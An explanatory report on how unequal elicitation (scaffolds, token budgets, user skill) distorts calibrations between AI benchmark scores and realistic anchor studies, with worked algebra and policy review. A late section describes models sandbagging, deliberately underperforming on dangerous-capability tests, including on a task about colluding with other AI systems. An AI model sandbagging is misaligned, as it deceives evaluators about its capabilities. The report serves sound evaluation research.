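# Elicitation mismatch between AI benchmark runs and high-fidelity capability studies

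## What benchmarks, anchor studies and elicitation are

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a dangerous virus. Government institutes and independent groups run similar tests. Most of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can give to any model and grade with little human work. Occasionally someone funds a realistic study instead, in which people do the work in a laboratory or a model attacks a full practice network. Such studies can take months and cost millions of dollars, so evaluators would like to predict their results from benchmark scores. The prediction can fail if the benchmark runs gave the model better tools, more time or more skilful prompting than the realistic study did, since the results then differ partly because of the help. This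 difference in help is called an *elicitation mismatch*.

### Why evaluators want a low score to mean something

The most important use of such a prediction is to rule out a danger. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, sets out the standard form of an "inability argument". A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how users, or the model itself, could bring about an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also complete. If the model still fails after developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further) for those tasks, they conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous even with every restriction removed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same argument to cyberattacks and also requires the developer to explain why the evaluation is sufficient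 evidence of inability. A fitted relation between results on cheap tests and results on realistic ones is one way to do this.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate a dangerous level of capability. If the model stays below those scores, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. More expensive "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, check the automated results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so these rules may change.

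A low score is more informative than a high one. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests of eight AI companies. They took poor performance on biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but considered good performance highly ambiguous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) similarly states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Conclusions about risk therefore depend heavily on low scores, but weak elicitation also produces low scores.

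OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so no one can argue that Astra is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. That argument can still be made for weaker models and for other dangers.

### Proxies and anchors

A *proxy* is a cheap, repeatable test, usually a benchmark, whose score stands in for a capability that is expensive to measure. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, a model answers questions, often with images, about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, but the test involves no laboratory work. The questions are hard. Ho and Berg quote an average score of 22.1 per cent for expert virologists who had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities.

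An *anchor study*, or anchor, is an expensive, realistic study of what a model, or people using it, can accomplish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols.

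That trial is also a *human uplift study*, a usually randomised experiment that compares people with AI access to people without it. Its result is the difference between the two groups, which is a different kind of number from a model's benchmark score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift", including OpenAI's occasional use of it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

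An anchor study doesn't have to involve people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range (a practice network for attackers) called The Last Ones, where a model works alone through a 32-step attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has results for five models on that range, compared with ten models on a set of 71 shorter hacking puzzles.

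The shortage is worse in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds benchmarks, estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions. Running a finished benchmark on another model costs a fraction of what it cost to develop. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat uplift studies once a year, but not for every model. It considers only one study so far, the trial by Hong and colleagues, large enough. Even that trial measured a changing mix of models rather than each one separately, because participants could switch freely among models from three companies and new models were added while it was running.

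### Calibration, and the scale it uses

For the next model, which has no trial, SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark results that move together with laboratory results. A few good studies could then anchor a much larger amount of cheap testing. *Calibration* means fitting the relation between proxy scores and anchor results on the models that have both.

The relation is more convenient to fit in logits than in percentages. The *logit* of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, a rate of 90 per cent about 2.2, and a rate of 10 per cent about −2.2. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so one can add effects on this scale without predicting a success rate below 0 or above 100 per cent.

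Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models score 20, 40 and 60 per cent on a benchmark, and that people using them succeed at a matching laboratory task 3, 8 and 17 per cent of the time. Those points lie close to the line

logit(anchor) = −2 + 1 × logit(proxy)

which puts the odds of success in the laboratory at roughly a seventh of the odds on the benchmark. Now a fourth model comes out and scores 30 per cent, and nobody has the money for another trial. The logit of 30 per cent is −0.85, the line gives −2.85, and that corresponds to a success rate of about 5.5 per cent. If the evaluator had decided beforehand to tolerate anything under 10 per cent, the model seems to pass. With three points the uncertainty around 5.5 is wide, though, and a careful evaluator would hold the top of the range against the limit.

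Where anchors are missing altogether, expert judgement can take their place. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Repeating this with harder and harder tasks produced a mapping from benchmark performance to risk. ("Expert elicitation" means drawing estimates out of people. It has nothing to do with drawing performance out of a model.)

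The invented calculation made two assumptions about elicitation. It assumed that a score of 30 per cent means the same thing for the fourth model as it would for the other three, and that the people in the trials got as much out of their models as the people the safety claim is about would.

### Elicitation, scaffolds and token budgets

*Elicitation* is everything evaluators or users do to draw out a model's capabilities, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning, repeated attempts, feedback and computing power. Giving the model a command line is elicitation, and so is having it write ten answers and picking the best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

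A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. The simplest kind is a loop in which the model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33 per cent in a simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent in the best public one. The best scaffolds also tend to use more computing power and often contain prompts written for the particular benchmark, so the loop itself probably does not explain the whole gap.

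The *token budget* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens. They give 64,000 tokens as a typical published budget for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They themselves allowed 5 million, and the cap on The Last Ones was 100 million.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the *target conditions*, meaning the elicitation that the safety claim is about. A claim about a lone amateur with a chat subscription requires less elicitation than a claim about a state's hackers. OpenAI's 2025 framework aims to elicit everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the best scaffolds available at the time. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because techniques keep improving.

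### The elicitation gap and METR's 2024 guidelines

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the observed performance and the performance that better elicitation would have produced. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits the idea to Apollo Research, METR and AISI, all of which test advanced models. METR published guidelines for dealing with the gap in 2024, when GPT-4 was still the obvious reference model. Their advice on tools and agents is now more outdated than their classification of failures.

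An evaluator cannot do all the work that a determined attacker might do later. METR dealt with this by doing some basic elicitation on a set of practice tasks, moving to a separate set of test tasks, and treating each remaining failure according to how easily somebody could fix it.

Some failures have little to do with capability, such as when the model refuses on ethical grounds, a bug in the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unspent. METR called these *spurious bottlenecks*. A little training or a bug fix would remove them on nearly any task, so evaluators should correct them even in the final test, by patching the run, repeating it, or counting it as a success.

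*Real bottlenecks* are failures with no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a tricky technical concept or cannot use something it read much earlier. METR wanted an honest effort to fix them on the practice tasks, but any such failure in the final test would still count.

*Trade-offs* are failures where a fix for the current task might hurt performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step can run out of tokens on a long task, but making it hurry would lower its scores on tasks that need care. METR let evaluators either patch these failures like spurious ones, or work on them in practice and accept what remained.

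METR acknowledged that all this was informed guesswork. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation using the method or confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural ones. It also warned that misclassified failures could make the capability estimate too low, if an evaluator overlooks an easy fix, or too high, if an evaluator dismisses a real failure as spurious.

Calibration is complicated by the fact that elicitation problems are easier to fix in benchmark runs than in anchor studies. An evaluator can repair a broken scaffold and have new benchmark scores within a week, but researchers can't reopen an eight-week laboratory trial to correct for a participant who never thought to send the model a photograph. Repairs therefore tend to affect the proxy scores and not the anchor results.

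### A mismatched pair

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a model, M, on a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. M runs in a scaffold with web search, a Python interpreter and DNA analysis software, and can use up to 10 million tokens per question. It scores 60 per cent. The anchor for M is a trial in which 80 novices, after an afternoon's training, type questions into an ordinary chat window. They describe what they see at the bench badly or not at all, and most use a few tens of thousands of tokens a week. Ten per cent of the novices complete the task.

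This gives the calibration one data point, which pairs a proxy score of 60 with an anchor success rate of 10 per cent. Part of the gap between the two numbers exists because growing cells is harder than answering questions about them, and a calibration should capture that difference. The rest arose because the novices got less out of M than the scaffold did. Suppose the same novices would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time with the full agent. If the safety claim covers people who could set up such an agent, the trial was an *under-elicited anchor*, meaning that it drew out less capability than the target conditions would. The calibration will then predict a 10 per cent success rate for a later model that also scores 60, when the true rate may be nearer 25 per cent.

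The two numbers alone don't show how much of the gap between them comes from the difference in conditions. Measuring that requires a *bridging run*, which tests the same model under two sets of conditions. The evaluator could have novices take the benchmark using M in a chat window. If they score 35 where the agent scored 60, the change in conditions lowers the benchmark score by 25 points. Its effect in the laboratory is harder to estimate, because a tool that helps with written questions may do little for someone whose cells keep dying.

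## How unequal elicitation distorts the fitted relation

A difference in elicitation can tilt the fitted line, move it up or down, or leave its predictions unharmed, depending on how the difference varies across AI models. Each case can be worked out with simple algebra. The set-up and numbers below are illustrative.

### Two shortfalls

Let θ (theta) be an AI model's latent capability, meaning how well it could do under the target conditions. Nobody observes θ directly. Evaluators see a proxy score X and, for a few models, an anchor result Y, both in logits:

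X = θ − u

Y = a + bθ − v

The *proxy shortfall*, u, is what the benchmark run failed to draw out, and the *anchor shortfall*, v, is what the realistic study failed to draw out. Each logit of capability adds b logits of success in the anchor study, and the constant a sets the overall level. X and θ count logits above some weak reference model, so a score of 5 doesn't mean 99 per cent on the benchmark. This setup omits sampling noise.

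If both shortfalls were zero, a plot of Y against X would recover a and b. To see what the evaluator gets otherwise, replace θ with X + u:

Y = a + bX + (bu − v)

The evaluator who fits a line to X and Y does not observe the bracketed term. Any part of it that is the same for every model shifts the intercept, any part that rises or falls with X changes the slope, and the rest looks like scatter.

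### When every model loses the same amount

Suppose under-elicitation lowers every benchmark score by one logit and doesn't affect the anchors. With a = −4 and b = 1, the points lie on Y = −3 + X, so the slope is right but the intercept is one logit too high. The new model's benchmark score is also one logit too low, so the two errors cancel. If its capability is 5, it scores 4, and the line correctly predicts 1.

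Medical statisticians have studied the same problem. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated models that predict a patient's risk from measurements such as body weight. The predicted risks stayed accurate on average, even with poor measurements, as long as the measurements had the same kind of error when researchers built the model and when doctors used it. The predictions became inaccurate when the measurement method changed between those two stages. A constant change, such as a new glucose monitor that reads slightly higher, made the model overestimate risk for all patients but barely affected how it ranked them.

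This gives a developer a reasonable defence of a mismatched calibration. The benchmark runs may have had better tools than the anchor studies, but if they always had the same advantage, and the new model's run had it too, the mismatch does no harm to the prediction. For a constant shortfall the error is

prediction − truth = b(u_old − u_new) − v

and the first term vanishes when the old and new shortfalls are equal.

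The defence fails once the test improves, because better elicitation then makes the prediction worse. If a better scaffold means the new model's run loses nothing, the model scores 5 instead of 4. The old line then gives 2 logits, or 88 per cent, when the true figure is 73 per cent. Luijken and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medicine, where very careful measurement during development can make predictions worse if doctors later measure less carefully.

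Keeping the protocol identical may not be enough either, because u depends on the model as well as the protocol. A scaffold that suits one model can hold another back. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, point out that a scaffold effect cancels from comparisons only when it is the same for every model and the models share the same conditions. They also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models under two scaffolds agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so a constant shortfall may be a fair approximation on some benchmarks and a bad one on others.

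The anchor shortfall v also stays in the formula no matter how carefully the evaluator repeats the benchmark protocol, so under-elicited anchors still make the prediction too low.

### When stronger models lose more

A fixed token budget can lower strong models' scores more than weak models', because strong models can make use of more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found roughly this pattern on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The two oldest of their six models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, larger budgets produced almost no gain for any model.

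The effect of scaffolds is less predictable. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, then ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus scored 56 per cent on these with its worst scaffold and 84 per cent with its best, a difference of about 1.4 logits. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault, and part of the gap may come from the simplest scaffold having somewhat different tools. The same change of scaffold can therefore produce a shortfall that shrinks with capability on one set of tasks and stays large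 on another.

For the algebra, suppose the shortfall is a fixed share k of capability, so that u = kθ and X = (1 − k)θ. With no anchor shortfall, the fitted slope is

b / (1 − k)

which is steeper than b. A proxy that compresses the differences between models makes each point of proxy score look more important than it is.

Now take the true relation Y = −4 + θ and a low-budget benchmark that reads 0.8θ. Four models with capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 on it, and their anchor results are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The line through these points is Y = −4 + 1.25X. A high-budget benchmark with no shortfall would have given Y = −4 + X. A fifth model then arrives with a capability of 5, so the correct prediction is 1 logit, or 73 per cent. What the evaluator predicts depends on the budgets:

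| Budget in the calibration runs | Budget for the new model | New model's score | Predicted logit | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Low | High | 5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| High | Low | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| High | High | 5 | 1 | 73% |

In the second row, the slope of 1.25 corrects for a compression that the high-budget score did not have, so the prediction is much too high. In the third row, the score is compressed and nothing corrects for it, so an evaluator who relied on the prediction would think the model succeeds half the time when it succeeds nearly three times in four.

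The low-budget calibration works perfectly when the new run is also low-budget, so the defence of consistent testing holds for any shortfall that follows a stable pattern, even if it isn't constant, provided the pattern continues. But the pattern might change even if the protocol doesn't. If the budget reduced the fifth model's measured capability by 30 per cent instead of 20, the model would score 3.5 and the line would predict 59 per cent, which is 14 points too low. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a large shared range. The size of the range matters because a matched but tight budget leaves this error in place.

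### Drift over time

Newer models are usually stronger, so a shortfall that changes with release date is easy to mistake for one that changes with capability. Suppose the best available model gains g logits a year, but evaluators keep using an old scaffold, and the shortfall it causes grows by d logits a year. The fitted slope is then bg / (g − d), which is again 1.25 when g = 1, d = 0.2 and b = 1. The calibration points can be identical to those in the example above.

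The cause of the shortfall makes no difference for the next leading model, as long as both trends continue, but it matters for a small, cheap model released late. Suppose that in year 5, when the leading model has a capability of 5, a company releases a small model with a capability of 2. If the shortfall follows the date, the small model loses a full logit and scores 1. The fitted line then predicts −2.75, about 6 per cent, but the true value is −2, about 12 per cent, so the prediction is half what it should be. This error matters because weaker models are the ones for which developers can still argue inability.

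If evaluators improve their scaffolds every year, the drift can go in the opposite direction. The shortfall then shrinks over time, which makes the fitted line too flat. Its predictions are too high for weak models released late and too low for a model that jumps ahead of the trend.

### Variation with no pattern

Published scores often come from whichever scaffold each developer preferred, and the choice of scaffold can make a large difference. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They found that the choice changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267 and also changed the ranking of models.

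If such differences are unrelated to capability, the fitted slope is on average

b × Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(u))

where Var is the variance. This is always flatter than b. Some of the high scores are high because the scaffold was good, and those models do no better than others of the same capability in the anchor study. With a standard deviation of 1.5 logits for capability and 0.75 for the shortfall, the slope falls to 0.8 of its true value.

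Random variation in the anchor shortfall leaves the slope right on average but adds scatter. With only three or four anchors, that scatter alone can ruin the estimate.

A flattened line pulls predictions towards the average of the old models. This is appropriate for a new model in the same capability range that is tested just as haphazardly. But the model evaluators care about is usually stronger than all the old ones. If its capability is three logits above their average, a slope of 0.8 makes the prediction 0.6 logits too low on average, even if the test stays the same. Testing the new model carefully doesn't correct this. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, when measurements were noisier during development than in later use, the predicted risks were too close to the average, and the actual log-odds of the outcome varied two to three times as much as the predictions implied.

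### The omitted-variable formula

All these changes of slope follow from one formula. Let z measure elicitation, for instance the token budget of the benchmark run in factors of ten. An evaluator with enough data could fit the anchor result to both the proxy score and z:

Y = α + βX + γz + residual

Here γ (gamma) is the effect of one more unit of elicitation on the anchor result among models with the same proxy score. Most evaluators leave z out and fit Y to X alone. Let δ (delta) be the slope from a regression of z on X, so that z = constant + δX + residual. Putting this into the first equation gives

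slope without z = β + γδ

The bias is the elicitation effect times the regression slope of elicitation on the proxy score. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, calls this Cochran's formula and proves it algebraically for least-squares lines, so it holds exactly in any data set, including a calibration with only a few models.

Suppose each tenfold increase in the benchmark token budget adds half a logit to the proxy score. If two models have the same score, the one given ten times as many tokens is half a logit weaker, so γ = −0.5 when b = 1. Suppose also that higher-scoring models got larger budgets, with the base-10 log of the budget rising by 0.4 for each extra logit of score. The bias in the fitted slope is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, so a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.8.

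The earlier example fits too if z is the shortfall u itself, so that γ = b = 1. In the low-budget runs, u rises by 0.2 whenever X rises by 0.8, so δ is 0.25 and the slope is 1.25.

Random shortfalls cause bias even though they are unrelated to capability, because a run with an unusually large shortfall gives an unusually low proxy score. The shortfalls are therefore related to the proxy score, which makes δ negative and flattens the line.

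If γδ is negative and larger in magnitude than β, the fitted slope changes sign, an example of Simpson's paradox. For example, the older, weaker models might have anchor studies with expert users, while the newer, stronger ones have anchor studies with untrained novices. Within each group, a higher benchmark score could go with a better anchor result, even though the line through all the points slopes downwards. An evaluator would probably notice this reversal, but a slope of 0.8 looks normal even when it should be 1.

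### Why one condition per model is not enough

The formula gives the size of the bias if γ is known, but the calibration data usually can't determine γ. For example, the four low-budget points above lie on Y = −4 + 1.25X. The benchmark may miss a fifth of each model's capability, with each logit of capability adding one logit in the anchor study, or it may miss nothing, with each logit adding 1.25. Both explanations produce the same four points. Their predictions differ only when a new model gets a high budget. If that model scores 5, the right prediction is 1 under the first explanation and 2.25 under the second.

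Testing more models in the same way would not show which explanation is correct, because the results would fall on the same line under either one. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that different values of the unknowns fit the data equally well. Raising any model's θ by some amount c, its proxy shortfall by c, and its anchor shortfall by bc leaves every observed number unchanged.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, had this problem with METR's data on how long a task AI agents can complete. They asked whether models released since September 2024 had improved especially on hard tasks, but evaluators almost never run newer models in older scaffolds. When the researchers used a single scaffold with models from both periods, only one newer model remained in the hardest group of tasks, and it wasn't a reasoning model. They turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest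 problems that needs no scaffold, and found a gain of about 0.4 logits on hard problems beyond what the models' results on easier problems predicted. Calibration can't avoid the problem this way, because any anchor study involves some choice of tools, users and time. Delay also makes the gaps harder to fill. Meng and colleagues note that companies no longer serve the leading models of the earlier period, so nobody can do the missing runs now.

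Separating the two effects requires models that ran under several conditions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used such data for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, covering 38 models in 112 combinations of model and scaffold, or about three scaffolds per model. Its statistical model estimates a separate ability for each AI model and each scaffold. The estimated model abilities had a correlation of 0.974 with those from a single scaffold that all the models shared. This result is encouraging but limited, because the shared scaffold supplied about a third of the combinations, and the study suggests that the small number of scaffolds per model may explain the high correlation.

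The overlap also has to connect the whole data set. If one group of models ran only in scaffold A and another only in scaffold B, a difference between the groups could come from either the models or the scaffolds. A Bayesian analysis will still produce an estimate by combining the data with prior assumptions, but Hardy and colleagues warn that those assumptions can't replace the missing overlap. Adding benchmark tasks doesn't help much either when the main problem is that too few scaffolds were tried. In that situation, across the benchmarks they studied, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

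In an extreme case, the scaffold does so much of the task that the score barely reflects the model's capability. Zhang and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark whose standard scaffold automatically retries failed requests, removes duplicate records and submits the result. Kimi and Claude models both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8. Such a proxy can't be used for calibration, because X hardly changes when θ does. The researchers then left those decisions to the models and graded the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored between 0 and 0.974, and both changes were needed to separate them.

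### Which way the prediction errs

For a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, only a prediction that is too high errs towards caution. The table assumes that b is positive and, except in the last two rows, that the anchor studies elicited as much capability as the target conditions would. "On trend" means that the new model is as strong as the calibration models' trend suggests for its release date.

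| Proxy shortfall in the calibration | New model and its benchmark run | Prediction | Errs towards caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Less elicitation | Too low | No |
| Same for every model | Same elicitation and same shortfall | Correct | No error |
| Same for every model | More elicitation | Too high | Yes |
| Same for every model | Less elicitation | Too low | No |
| Grows with capability | Same elicitation, pattern continues | Correct | No error |
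| Grows with capability | Same elicitation, but a larger loss than the pattern implies | Too low | No |
| Grows with capability | More elicitation | Too high | Yes |
| Grows with capability | Less elicitation | Too low | No |
| Grows with release date | Same elicitation, on trend | Correct | No error |
| Grows with release date | Same elicitation, weaker than the trend | Too low | No |
| Grows with release date | Same elicitation, stronger than the trend | Too high | Yes |
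| Shrinks with release date | Elicitation keeps improving, on trend | Correct | No error |
| Shrinks with release date | Elicitation keeps improving, weaker than the trend | Too high | Yes |
| Shrinks with release date | Elicitation keeps improving, stronger than the trend | Too low | No |
| Varies at random | Same mix of conditions, stronger than the old average | Too low on average | No |
| Varies at random | Full elicitation, stronger than the old average | Either way | Depends on the sizes |
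| Same for every model, and the anchors also fell short by a constant amount | Same elicitation | Too low for the target conditions | No |
| Same for every model, and the anchors also fell short by a constant amount | More elicitation | Either way, since the errors partly cancel | Depends on the sizes |

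## Setting the target conditions and recording departures from them

The proxy shortfall u and the anchor shortfall v are both measured from the target conditions, so neither is defined until the evaluator decides whose elicitation the safety claim is about. The same data can therefore be good enough for one claim and misleading for another.

### Novices, skilled teams and models acting alone

In the invented trial of model M, the anchor shortfall is zero if the claim is about novices with a chat window. If the claim is about novices who can set up an agent, and they would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time instead of 10, the shortfall is logit(0.25) − logit(0.10), or about 1.1 logits.

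The choice of target conditions also changes the proxy shortfall, u. If the claim is about people with agents, the benchmark run matches the target conditions. If the claim is about people with chat windows, who might have scored 35 per cent where the agent scored 60, the run overstates their performance by about 1 logit, so u is about −1.

Company policies contain several kinds of claims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. A separate threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates. The policy also covers AI systems that might carry out sabotage themselves.

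For a novice, the target includes whatever the product offers by default, so it rises when a company adds web search or an agent mode to its subscription. A skilled team can write its own scaffold, try hundreds of prompts and pick the best of many attempts. If it has downloaded or stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A team that reaches the model through the company's servers usually has to work around the safeguards instead.

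When the model acts alone, the target doesn't depend on a user's skill. The target is what the model could do if it tried, with the tools, permissions and computing power it would have in deployment. The evaluator therefore has to ask whether the model tried in the test.

Evaluators usually do better to make separate claims for separate actors, each with its own target, and to admit when an anchor can't support one of them. Using the most capable attacker as the target for every claim may seem safer, but the available anchors are often trials with novices, which can't show what a state laboratory would achieve. The evaluator would be replacing a modest, measurable shortfall with an enormous one that they would have to guess.

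### Bounding what people could do and what the model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure for putting an upper bound on how well a model might perform in deployment. It distinguishes two purposes. *Human-bounding elicitation* bounds how much a human adversary could get out of the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* bounds how dangerous the model might become if something in its deployment inputs unlocks otherwise hidden behaviour. The techniques are much the same, and many evaluations need both.

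To bound what human adversaries could do, a developer replaces them with a red team that is at least as capable. Judging the result then means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read everything it publishes, and the terrorists get no more from it than that.

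Few anchor studies set a bound in this way. A trial with novices estimates how often typical novices succeed, but a claim about attackers may depend on the most talented few among thousands. Results from eighty people with an afternoon's training don't bound what a group with one gifted member and six months could do. An evaluator who needs a bound has to recruit users stronger than the target or treat the difference as part of the anchor shortfall.

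The comparison of labour and skill also assumes that the deployment stays the same. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep improving its scaffolds for years, and no red team can represent all that future work. For a model that stays on secure servers, Redwood Research suggests treating the deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the evaluation as techniques improve. The target conditions for a calibration should therefore include a date.

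Generalization-bounding elicitation matters most for claims about models acting alone, because the model may do worse in the test than it would later. It might *sandbag* (underperform on purpose to look safe). It might keep some aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to remove it. Or it might imitate how a person would do the task when a less human method would work better. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as people doing the same tasks.

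One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to assist with any request. This training should remove an ordinary aversion to harm if it includes some dangerous tasks. It is a less convincing remedy for a model that sandbags only on the few tasks that matter most.

The developer can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself. This works if the model also underperforms during fine-tuning, the training signal penalises it for doing so, and the penalty is effective. Each of these conditions can fail. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on the task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task falls in the test half, training never penalises the underperformance. The training signal fails when the model can do better than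 the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers.

Redwood Research thought the models of its time could barely reason their way to sandbagging, but that judgement is too old to rely on for current models. In a calibration, if only the newest model sandbags on the benchmark, its score will be too low and so will the prediction. If the older models held back in their anchor studies, v is larger than the scaffold and token budget would suggest. A written record of conditions reveals neither problem. Fine-tuning might reveal them, as might a score well below the trend, although Redwood Research warns that many capabilities follow no smooth trend.

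### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and their elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools it will have in products.

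This wording ties the target to a scenario, so a company has to decide who the attacker is before it can tell whether its tests comply. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should also get enough time (20 business days is usually appropriate) and, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards. They should have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores, which METR's guidelines class as spurious bottlenecks.

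Meeting these standards doesn't make two tests comparable. A benchmark run from 2025 and a trial from 2027 could each use the best techniques of their day and still differ widely. The Code also lets companies run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at chosen points in a model's life without following Appendix 3. An evaluator would be most tempted to use the scores from these lighter tests as proxies.

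The Code also contains a simple form of prediction from benchmarks. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" partly because it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light benchmarks. These benchmark runs must meet the full evaluation standard, and the company must allow a wide margin for measurement error. Even so, if the reference model was better elicited than the new model, the new model could pass this part of the test despite being more capable than the reference model.

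The rules on documentation, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, are more useful to someone building a calibration. Before release, a company must describe to the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model and how the scores compare across evaluation settings, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release. Judging by the glossary, developers can support the use of a test as a proxy by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, which is close to what a record of conditions does. But outsiders may see little of this, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

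The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) put the start of enforcement a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* confirmed that enforcement began in 2026. Before enforcement began, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had compared Appendix 3.2 with what developers reported about eight leading models. The reported practices included flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some tests on weapons of mass destruction, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Either choice can raise a score considerably, so an evaluator who collects published results needs to know about both.

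### What companies commit themselves to

Anthropic's policy has become less specific about elicitation. Its first version, from 2023, set specific figures, including 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, arguing that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required that a model needing comprehensive testing be unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely accessible ways of enhancing it advanced surprisingly fast. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods triggered a new round of comprehensive testing.

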